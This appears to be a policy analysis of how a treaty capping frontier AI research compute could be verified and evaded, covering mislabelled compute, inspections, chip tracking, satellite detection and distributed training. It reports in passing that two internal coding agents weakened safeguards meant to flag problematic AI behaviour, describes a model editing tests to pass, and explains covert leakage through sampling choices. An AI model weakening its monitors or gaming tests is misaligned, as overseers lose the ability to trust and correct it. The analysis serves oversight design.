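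A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could process about two billion tokens a day if it ran a model the size of Kimi K2.7 Code at a tenth of its peak speed. At three million tokens per completed software task, that is enough for roughly 700 tasks a day, more than three times the number in the whole example project. The experiments themselves might need many more chips, but a use restriction would do almost nothing to limit AI assistance below the treaty's threshold. Researchers there would not need to split their work into innocuous-looking tasks, because there would be no filter to evade.

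The provider can link an outside customer's requests, payments and times of use, but it cannot inspect the code that the customer assembles from the answers or the experiments the customer runs on its own machines. To connect the provider's records to that work, the verifier would have to inspect the customer. Linking records on the provider's side has a precedent. Brown and colleagues recount that Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign against about thirty targets by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, each of which had looked harmless.

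Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed after the Fable dispute that the company with the best model should be barred from using it on frontier AI, while everyone else keeps access. Enforcing such a rule requires less judgment about content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes methods that examine what users send to a model from methods that control who may use it. A verifier could require the second kind for the reference developer's research staff, who would have no accounts on any model except for registered tests in which the model is the object of the experiment. Any unregistered request from a researcher would then be a violation, however innocuous it looked.

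Splitting also works less well inside a company, because the answers end up in the same code repository and the experiments run under the same job scheduler. An auditor can therefore start from a finished experiment and trace who or what wrote its code. OpenAI's reports show that a developer can sort its researchers' past agent use by phase of research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that agents leave extensive logs and can feasibly be monitored continuously, which is neither practical nor socially acceptable for people.

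A sudden ban should also visibly reduce a laboratory's output. If OpenAI's researchers lost more than three days of agent work for every day of their own, the number of experiments per researcher, which the company tracks, would presumably fall. A laboratory that reported no AI assistance but kept running experiments at the old rate would need to explain the discrepancy.

Internal monitoring is poor evidence against a developer, because the developer owns the records and its engineers and agents can edit the monitor. OpenAI says its figures cover most of its agents' use but not all, because its tools change so quickly. An auditor of a less candid company would have to worry about the rest. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

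Scher would therefore place auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors with access to the repository and the scheduler would rarely have to guess whether 200 tasks belong to one project, and would more often have to argue with the company about the project's purpose.

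## Relabelling research as product, safety or customer work

If an auditor found the 20,000 H100-equivalents that the reference developer booked as quality testing, the engineers would probably agree that they ran the experiments and add, truthfully, that customers will get a better product. Most work in an AI company serves several purposes at once, so a company that wants to hide research can often record it under a heading it can defend. The rules for the reference developer rely on boundaries between research and product engineering, between capability and safety research, and between training and inference, and honest officials could disagree about where each boundary runs.

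### Making a released model cheaper to run

Running a model for customers is expensive, so companies employ engineers to cut the cost. The engineers may store the model's parameters in a less precise number format, handle more requests at once, or train a smaller copy that answers nearly as well. But research also requires running models. If the reference developer's engineers cut the chips needed to run its models by 20%, its research agents can do 25% more work per chip. The engineers may have found the improvement by training and comparing dozens of small models with slightly different designs, which is also how researchers look for a more capable design.

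Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) counts some of this work as research. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks so that people can track how much of it AI has taken over, and one group of tasks covers keeping the service that customers use stable, fast and recoverable. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with this list, so the low success rate with serving code that EconoTimes reported was for tasks that the list counts as research.

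The list would be harsh as a legal definition, because the use rule would bar the reference developer from letting a model help repair a customer-facing service that had crashed. But if drafters removed the serving tasks from the list, a company could test new model designs and call the tests serving work.

felipecalerof would count computing as research if the company controls it and its output benefits research in some way. This settles many cases in the verifier's favour. Cheaper serving code would count as soon as the research side used it, and the job scheduler's records would show which jobs loaded it. A company could keep the new code off its research machines, but would then lose much of the benefit. The difficulty is that almost everything in an AI company benefits research in some way, including the revenue from customers, so somebody would still have to decide how indirect a benefit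 may be.

### Safety research that makes a better programmer

Suppose the company's safety team notices that a model in training has learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. The team builds practice tasks in which this trick fails. The model becomes more honest and a better programmer, because training now rewards only code that works. A capability team could have run the same project, but an auditor could read all of the safety team's plans and messages and find only concern for safety.

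Since a project's motives do not settle the matter, an official could look at its effects. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors measure how much post-training raises a model's general ability. They would allow training that improves specific safety measures, such as resistance to inputs designed to trick the model, if general ability did not rise much. The project in the example might fail this test despite its real safety benefit. A project could also pass the test and still speed up research, because an experiment on a small model can yield an idea that improves the next large one.

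The AI Futures Project mentions another approach, in which auditors estimate how much a company would gain by applying its safety research findings to its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the share of computing that the company must devote to safety. The auditors would have to forecast the value of findings that nobody has yet tried at full scale.

### Training that consists largely of inference

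In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and its parameters change only in the last step. The attempts are inference, and so is the scoring if a model does it.

The share of computing that goes to inference depends on how many of the model's attempts the developer trains it on. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes six, so generation takes a quarter of the operations if the model learns from every attempt. If the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns only from the best two, generation takes about 57% of the operations. Chips also work less efficiently when they generate text token by token than when they learn from a finished text. If they reach 10% of peak speed when generating and 40% when learning, generation would take about 84% of the chip time in the eight-attempt case.

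The attempts are only text, so the chips that generate them can be in a different building from the chips used for learning, or belong to a different company. The compute rule counts both kinds of work as research. But if the reference developer booked the generation as customer work, it could put all of its 50,000 permitted H100-equivalents into learning and use another 270,000 or so to generate attempts. An inspector visiting those 270,000 would see a model answering programming questions, just as it does for paying customers.

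Limiting some data centres to running models would not solve this problem. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors could confirm that certain data centres can run models but cannot pre-train them, but these data centres could still generate all the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. A rule based on the usual stages of development would also be hard to apply. Epoch AI considered organising its list of tasks by pre-training, post-training and inference but decided against it, because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, recur in several stages and others fit none of them well.

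### What a false label is worth

A use restriction fails if nobody challenges a false label. For example, if the October model writes training code that the records call commercial software, neither the use rule nor the capability rule affects that work.

A compute cap that depends on categories weakens gradually as more compute is mislabelled, but even small errors matter because the research category is so small. Under the August split, moving 1% of the 700,000 H100-equivalents that serve customers to capability research would add 7,000 to the 50,000 already there, an increase of 14%. Moving the 20,000 chips booked as quality testing would add 40%.

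A company can't evade a cap on total computing by relabelling its work, because the verifier only has to count chips. But if a treaty allowed the reference developer 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the company could use all of them for research. To guarantee that research gets no more than 50,000, a treaty that relied only on a total cap would have to set it at 50,000 and shut down 95% of the company's computing. felipecalerof opposes moratoriums on data centres partly because they hit customers as hard as research. A treaty meant to slow research without cutting off customers therefore has to limit research separately and police what counts as research.

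A company can also move chips from one purpose to another within days. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its newest class of models, Astra, to more secure research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing used for reinforcement learning on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI did this openly and published the figures, but a company that wanted to hide such a shift could make it just as fast between two audits.

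### What tax offices have learned

Many governments give tax relief for research and development, so companies have a reason to describe ordinary spending as research. A company under a compute cap would instead have a reason to describe research as ordinary work. In both cases, the company reports real spending under the more favourable heading.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured how much relabelling happens. A Chinese programme taxed qualifying high-technology firms at 15%, instead of the standard 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. The minimum was 5% until 2008, then 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A firm just below the minimum paid the full rate on all its profits, so it had a strong incentive to report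 slightly more research.

In the tax returns, many firms reported research spending just above the minimum. Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25% among large firms, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones. But Chinese accounting rules place research under administrative expenses, and the firms' other administrative expenses dropped sharply at exactly the same minimum. Some firms had evidently reported office costs as research. Chen and colleagues fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of all reported research. That figure depends on the model, but the drop in other administrative expenses is visible in the raw data.

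The firms mostly reclassified real expenses rather than inventing them, because the tax office held their trading partners' invoices. Chen and colleagues note that relabelling may be hard to identify "in any given audit", and it became visible only in the pattern across many firms. A verifier of AI companies would have too few firms for that, but it could look for the same pattern over time. If the reference developer's compute for quality testing grew by 20,000 H100-equivalents in the month the cap took effect, and its compute for capability research shrank by the same amount, the verifier would know which jobs to inspect first.

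Britain's tax authority, HMRC, audited a random sample of claims for research tax relief. ICAEW's *HMRC*, an article from an accountants' professional body, reports that the audits raised HMRC's estimate of error and fraud from 3.6% to 16.7% of the relief claimed for 2020–21. According to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), the share for the following year was 17.6%, and about half of small firms' claims were at least partly wrong. But haskelecon (2026), a blog that quotes HMRC's earlier report, notes that auditors found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims they examined. The other incorrect claims came from mistakes, carelessness or misrepresentation that nobody could prove. A verifier of AI companies should expect the same, so a rule that punishes only proven deceit would miss most mislabelling.

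Stricter enforcement helped. HMRC raised its compliance staff for research claims from about 100 to more than 500, required more information with each claim, and made a named company officer responsible for it. *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, a summary by the tax consultancy ABGI UK, gives an error and fraud rate of 6.4% for 2023–24 and a projection of about 5.3% for the following two years.

Even a low error rate, such as the 4.6% recorded in 2021–22 in the British scheme that mainly serves large companies, could be too high for a compute cap. If the reference developer mislabelled 4.6% of the 950,000 H100-equivalents outside its research category, and all of that compute actually went to capability research, it would gain about 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly doubling its compute for that research.

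### Publishing the safety work

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety work, so that auditors would mostly not have to judge whether work counts as safety or capability research. Auditors would still see the full records, approve each exception individually, and make sure that any capability progress was made public. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to independent safety organisations.

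Publishing everything would make safety research less useful, because a company will keep its best code and newest training methods out of its safety experiments, and the researchers will study models that differ from the ones in use. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests exempting code that would reveal a model's architecture. But a discovery about architecture can be a very valuable capability result, and the exemption would let a company redact part of it. Auditors would again have to judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a violation.

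If the reference developer can use a finding immediately and publish it three months later, it still gets a three-month lead from its safety chips. A short publication deadline would reduce this lead, but it would also pass capability findings more quickly to foreign companies that the limit does not bind.

### Customers who send the work back

Customer work has a different loophole. The reference developer could sell inference to an outside firm, which has the model attempt a million programming tasks, scores the attempts and sells the best ones back. The chips would have served a paying customer, and the developer would have material for its next round of reinforcement learning. Even without such a partner, the developer could train on the records of what its ordinary customers asked and received.

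The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. The first promise can be enforced only to the extent that inspectors can tell where data came from. Experts who write training tasks use AI tools, and their invoices would look the same whether a model wrote 5% of the material or 95%. Inspectors could run samples of the purchased text through the company's own models, as they might when they suspect distillation, but paraphrasing weakens that test. The second promise is easier to check because the customer records and the training data are both on the company's systems, so an auditor can search the training data for copies of customer records.

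Neither promise covers findings, so the outside firm could run the experiments itself and sell the reference developer a better training method without either side transferring data. If the firm is really a branch of the same company under another name, the verifier would also need to find out who owns it.

A company can also generate data before a limit begins. Suppose the reference developer expected a complete pause on research and spent the month beforehand generating text on 50,000 H100-equivalents. At a tenth of peak speed, with a model the size of GLM-5, it would produce about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times as much text as Z.ai used to pre-train that model. Most of it might be of little use, but the developer could select the best and train on it after the pause. A ban on training with data stockpiled before the pause would be hard to enforce, because files are easy to copy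 and hard to date.

### Checking the customer share against the bills

felipecalerof suggests a rough check on research computing: take everything the company owns and subtract the inference. The check is only as good as the inference figure, and felipecalerof points out that a dishonest laboratory could inflate it.

Invoices can limit the inflation, as they did in China. If the verifier knows how many tokens customers paid for and how much computing a token takes, it can calculate how many chips the customer work needed. A fake customer would then need paperwork and would have to pay. This is possible, since MiniMax has already used a shell company to access Claude, but each shell company leaves payment and registration records. Free users are a bigger problem because their traffic produces no invoices.

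A developer can also cheat by overstating the computing needed per token. Suppose the reference developer reports that its customer work uses 700,000 H100-equivalents running at an average of 10% of peak speed, when its engineers have actually reached 12%. The same work then needs only about 583,000, which frees the other 117,000 for research. That is more than twice what the compute rule allows, even though every invoice is genuine. To catch this, the verifier would have to measure what share of peak speed the chips reach, and measure again whenever the serving code improves.

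felipecalerof's backstop limit on single training runs would help when research passes as something else, because a very large run is harder to disguise. Such a run keeps thousands of chips working together on one model for weeks, and it draws on a large share of the company's staff and money. A limit on single runs also makes no distinction between safety, product and capability work, so the company gains nothing by arguing about purpose.

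The limit still needs a definition of a run. In reinforcement learning, a company could count only the learning step and leave out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. Generating them took more than half of the operations when the model learned from two of every eight attempts. felipecalerof wants total research compute to include the FLOP of all activities, even failed runs. It would make sense to count single runs the same way, with the attempts included.

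### Recomputing what the chips did

A company could also lie about which computation its chips performed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would make such lies risky. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would feed the traffic to a processor that computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data.

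Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data they were computed from. The company sends it to a secure facility that both sides monitor. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs, and compares the outputs. The verifier learns whether the declaration was true without reading the customers' messages.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If the reference developer misreported 20,000 of its 700,000 customer chips, and the same fraction of its traffic records were false, about 110 checks would give the same chance.

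Recomputing the declared work exposes false declarations but not misleading ones. If a company truthfully records which model it ran on which inputs but calls a research job quality testing, the recomputation will match the record every time. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to decide which work is permitted.

The paper also acknowledges ways around the device. The device monitors what leaves the building, so it does not directly prevent hidden work inside. A company could smuggle results out in the small random choices a model makes as it writes. The paper estimates that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to carry off a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation could shrink this channel by leaving fewer choices unexplained. But research findings are much smaller than models, and the finding that one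 training method beat another fits into a few bytes. The device would therefore be better at stopping a company from secretly training a model and taking it away than at stopping it from learning something. Nobody has tested a complete version, and inspectors would also need to make sure that the data centre has no other connection to the outside.

### Inspectors inside the company

Judging the purpose of research requires someone who can read the company's plans and talk to its staff. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each enter the other country's leading AI companies. They would have physical access to the sites and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI Frontiers argues that this needs no new technology, because companies already log their experiments and the jobs they submit. It says most of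 them also record employees' screens and keystrokes for training data.

Inspectors could then start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask what each one is for. They could also track how much inference the company uses internally, limit how long agents work without supervision, and check that no AI system starts a training run by itself. Inspectors would reach the quality-testing case early if its 20,000 chips ran as one job. But the company could split the work into 2,500 eight-chip jobs, which inspectors working down from the largest job would take a long time to reach. AI Frontiers proposes having AI systems read the logs and pass suspicious cases to people, which would help with the small jobs if the inspectors trusted the logs.

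*Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would place auditors from an international agency in selected organisations, including those whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. The agency could also interview former researchers and track where they work, which would cover people who might continue the work after their old employer has stopped.

Companies would object that inspectors from a rival state would see their trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, because researchers change jobs and publish, breakthroughs appear on company-wide chat channels, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack the systems. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector would get the information legally and in an organized form, while a spy gets only part of it, late and at some risk. The less advanced side would gain more from the exchange,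 and it would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors might also see customers' confidential material, which is stored on the same systems. The AI Futures Project notes that AI auditors could reduce the exposure, because their operators can erase their memory after they have read the files. Both sides would first have to agree on which AI system to trust.

The objection is weaker for a domestic limit. American auditors would not have to report to Beijing, and the AI Futures Project believes embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough to police American companies. METR has already had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic gave it voluntarily and had little to lose by it.

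Even with full access, inspectors would still have to judge hard cases, such as whether the practice tasks that stopped a model from cheating were safety research. HMRC's record shows that officials can make such decisions and that most survive a challenge. HMRC upheld its original decision in 214 of the 251 reviews it concluded in 2023–24. But the average check took 246 days. In that time, 20,000 H100-equivalents at peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, some 400 times the draft treaty's limit for a single run. A verifier would need the power to stop a disputed job while it decides, which would sometimes delay honest work.

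Rules that depend on judgment also invite lobbying. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to accept that their systems are safe, and doubts that it would be easy to build an institution that resists this pressure. Bribery is also harder to prove. Chips that exceed a numerical limit are evidence against a regulator who was bribed to overlook them, whereas an assessor who was bribed to classify a capability project as safety research can defend the decision as a matter of opinion. A government could also abuse the assessors' discretion to punish a company it dislikes.

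In Chen and colleagues' model, relabelling costs firms more when the authorities concentrate their monitoring on fewer of them, which is somewhat encouraging because only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier. A verifier could afford several inspectors for each company and rotate them before they grew too close to the staff. A company would find it harder to win over inspectors from a rival state, but their own government might want them to find violations or to be slow in clearing an honest project.

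## Undeclared clusters and what gives them away

Inspectors who read a company's logs and question its staff can settle most disputes about what its declared chips are doing, but they learn nothing about chips the company never declared, such as the 20,000 H100-equivalents in the reference developer's rented warehouse. That warehouse would hold about 2,500 servers, cost around $1 billion to equip and use as much electricity as more than 20,000 American homes. Somebody had to make, sell and ship the chips and find a building with enough power and cooling, and somebody has to repair them every day. A verifier can look for traces of each step, but its chances of finding the cluster depend heavily on the cluster's size.

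### Size, power and speed

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip in normal operation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) prices an H100 at $25,000, and its share of the servers and networking brings the cost to about $50,000.

| H100-equivalents | Power with cooling | Hardware cost | What it resembles | What could find it |
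| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 11 kW | $0.4 million | One server, with the power draw of a home car charger | Chip sales records, an informant |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $50 million | About 30 cabinets in one large room, with the power draw of a mid-sized factory | Chip and payment records, the electricity supplier, staff, an inspection |
| 50,000 | 70 MW | $2.5 billion | A large data centre building, with the power draw of a small city | All of these, plus satellite images, permits and grid records |

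The power figures assume H100s, and other chips need very different amounts of power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, uses 946 megawatts before cooling for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. The Chinese company Huawei's Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of Huawei chips would give off about two and a half times as much heat as an equally capable cluster of the newest American chips.

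A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has a peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, it can perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A company with one room of unreported chips could therefore complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit every month. The electricity for each run would cost about $100,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, so the real time could be nearer two weeks.

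Eight chips would need almost ten years for the same run, and 50,000 would need about 14 hours. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, a frontier model. At the pace of the 29-day run, that would take 1,000 chips five years and 50,000 chips 38 days. Training a frontier model in secret would therefore take either a large building or many small ones, although many experiments on better training methods need only a few chips.

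### Making and moving the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the high-bandwidth memory they use. A verifier can count the chips leaving the factories, then subtract those found in declared data centres and those that have broken or gone out of use. The remainder is the most that anyone can be hiding.

A state with its own chip factories might not declare all of their output. In China the obvious supplier would be Huawei, which is short of memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Nvidia sells chips by the million, so that would still be far more than a hidden project needs. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips at Huawei's factories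 too, and unexplained memory imports would be one of the better clues.

After chips leave the factory, they pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, and the records get worse. The warehouse needs only 20,000 chips, so the reference developer might fill it without any illegal shipments, using some of the hundreds of thousands or more that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner.

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have produced some evidence of how well smugglers do. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It said 400 A100s, an older model, had got through, while agents had stopped 50 H200s and ten computers containing H100s. In December it announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s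 and H200s, in which participants replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At Rahman's price, $160 million would buy about 6,400 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

In a larger case, in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They allege that the group diverted at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025, enough to buy roughly 12,000 H100s with their servers, and set out dummy servers to satisfy people who came to check. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss dummy servers, so inspections need to include checking serial numbers and testing that the machines run.

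Prosecutors know only about the smugglers they have caught, so these quantities are a minimum. The cases show that shipments large enough for a 1,000-chip cluster can get through while a government is looking for them, and that smuggling several thousand chips leaves a trail of payments, shipping papers and accomplices.

### What satellites and permits show

AI data centres look different from warehouses and factories because of the equipment around them. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They estimate the power of the computers inside from the number and size of the fans. In the United States, diesel generators and gas turbines usually need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists how many there are and how much power each can supply.

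The analysts usually start with a lead. For example, a newspaper reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, and other information narrowed the search to Madison County. In satellite images of the county, the analysts found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon data centre they already knew of in Indiana.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalogue has 96 sites, up from 86 in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the share as 44%. Most of the sites' owners had issued press releases, applied for permits and talked to journalists, so the 46% does not measure the chance of finding a secret site. The other 54% is not necessarily hidden either, since Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites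 and on those that opened in 2024 or later.

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was a harder test because the analysts had to rely largely on images and on announcements by Huawei and the local government. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. Coloured smears left by turning fan blades in satellite images showed that the first building was running by June 2025. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above its cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they judged that it was not yet at full capacity. By May that building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

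The site now has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The images do not show the chips, so Epoch AI inferred their type from what Huawei had available. It took the share of racks in use, about 76%, from a published report. A government running a secret project would withhold this information or falsify it.

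*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, has case studies of a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The images of these sites did not match what the companies had announced. The main argument for using such images is that a verifier can check a construction schedule without trusting the builder. The federation accepts that a satellite cannot see a chip, but argues that images are still good evidence of construction and of a site's approximate capacity. It was responding to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use.

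The method works much worse on small sites. The federation limits its study to data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and have none of the usual signs. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold significant computing power. The warehouse, at 28 megawatts, is well below both limits, and even the 50,000-chip cluster in the table is close to them. Some large sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips, although Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips run hotter.

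Searching a whole country with commercial satellite images is expensive. The images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China once would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. Governments have their own satellites, and free low-resolution images are good enough to show land clearing. But a company that moves chips into an existing building doesn't need to clear land, and a former factory may already have a suitable grid connection. The electricity supplier would know about the new load, so its records would probably be more useful than images.

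The reference developer could also hide its 20,000 chips inside a declared data centre. Epoch AI's estimates of how much power a site's computers draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For a fleet of a million chips, an error of that size is equivalent to 400,000 chips, 20 times the number hidden. A power meter would be more accurate, but data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity, which leaves room for the 2% increase from the hidden chips, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site.

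Running the chips also takes staff. Based on Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Rahman calculates that hardware fails about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate the warehouse would have almost ten failures a day and would need a permanent crew, any of whom might talk. The 1,000-chip room would have one failure every two days, which a couple of loyal technicians could handle.

### Counting chips instead of looking for buildings

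Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to detect, many sites can work together on one training run, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain that a verifier could watch. Inspectors would visit every known data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. After that, they would only have to track new chips and any that are moved. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to chip monitoring, staff interviews and intelligence work. Their proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so they would not cover the 29-day run on 1,000 chips.

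A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. A thief who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Rahman adds that existing chips lack the feature and that engineers can add it only to chips that already have suitable firmware. A register based on location reports would therefore be incomplete for as long as today's chips remain useful.

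*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The project estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent, China at hiding the chips and the United States at looking for them. Holding unmonitored computing to 0.1% is therefore at the optimistic end of the range.

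Applied to the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, each taken as one H100-equivalent, the range would be 20,000 to about 280,000 chips. The lower figure is the size of the warehouse, and the upper is more than five times what the compute rule allows the reference developer for capability research. The scenario's numbers are larger because the world will have many more chips by the time of its deal. The same reader gives the group's median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of more than 100 million. According to a reply, this median does not yet allow for the chance that somebody detects the project.

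All of these figures are guesses by a small team whose members had differing intuitions and say they remain very uncertain. The range still matters for the design of a deal, because a hidden project's share of the world's computing can fall even if nobody finds it. Plan A deliberately lets monitored computing grow while holding back better algorithms, on the view that algorithms leak to secret projects and chips do not. Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that the extra chips are "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly redirect all of them to AI research if the deal collapsed.

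### Sixteen chips at a time

The draft treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. An operator could therefore put 16 H100s in each of many ordinary buildings and connect them over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which several clusters share one run, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own machines. Policy debates often confuse the two. A cheating company or state would want distributed training, which Kryś and colleagues warn could make forbidden runs harder to detect and shut down.

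Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google researchers introduced in 2023, can use much slower ones. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, about 20 steps in several of Rahman's examples, then sends out a compressed record of how its copy has changed. Every site applies the average of all the changes, and the cycle repeats. For a model with 160 billion parameters at four bytes each, the uncompressed record would be 640 gigabytes and take 14 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. Compressed 150 times, it would take less than six minutes.

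The sites waste some of their computing power. Rahman multiplies the operations they perform by an efficiency factor, η, which combines four losses:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first term, η_H, covers the loss from synchronising only occasionally, which was between 2% and 10% in these runs. The compression term, η_comp, covers a loss of about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from η_rep, because averaging copies that have drifted apart can waste 10% to 85% of the work. The last term, η_act, applies only when one copy of the model is split between sites. A separate factor, χ, accounts for memory, because a small site can hold only a small model, and a small model gains less and less from a very long run.

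Thirty-four sites with 16 chips each, running for two years at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. With η at 0.37, these are worth 10^25 operations in a single data centre, and with χ at 0.63, the resulting model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10^24. The same 544 chips in a single room would do more than four times as much useful work and draw less than a megawatt. But an unregistered room of that size would itself be a violation, while each of the 34 sites is below the threshold, so an inspector who found one would still have to prove that it belonged to a larger cluster.

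| Training run | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run in one data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, where the EU's AI Act requires safety tests | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25, the estimate for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
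| 10^26, the threshold in a Californian law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

In Rahman's table, each of the cheater's runs can last up to 740 days. This limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Beyond that length, somebody who started later with better chips and methods would finish with a better model. At today's rates the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would cut growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives about two years. A treaty that slows everybody else therefore makes a long secret run more worthwhile.

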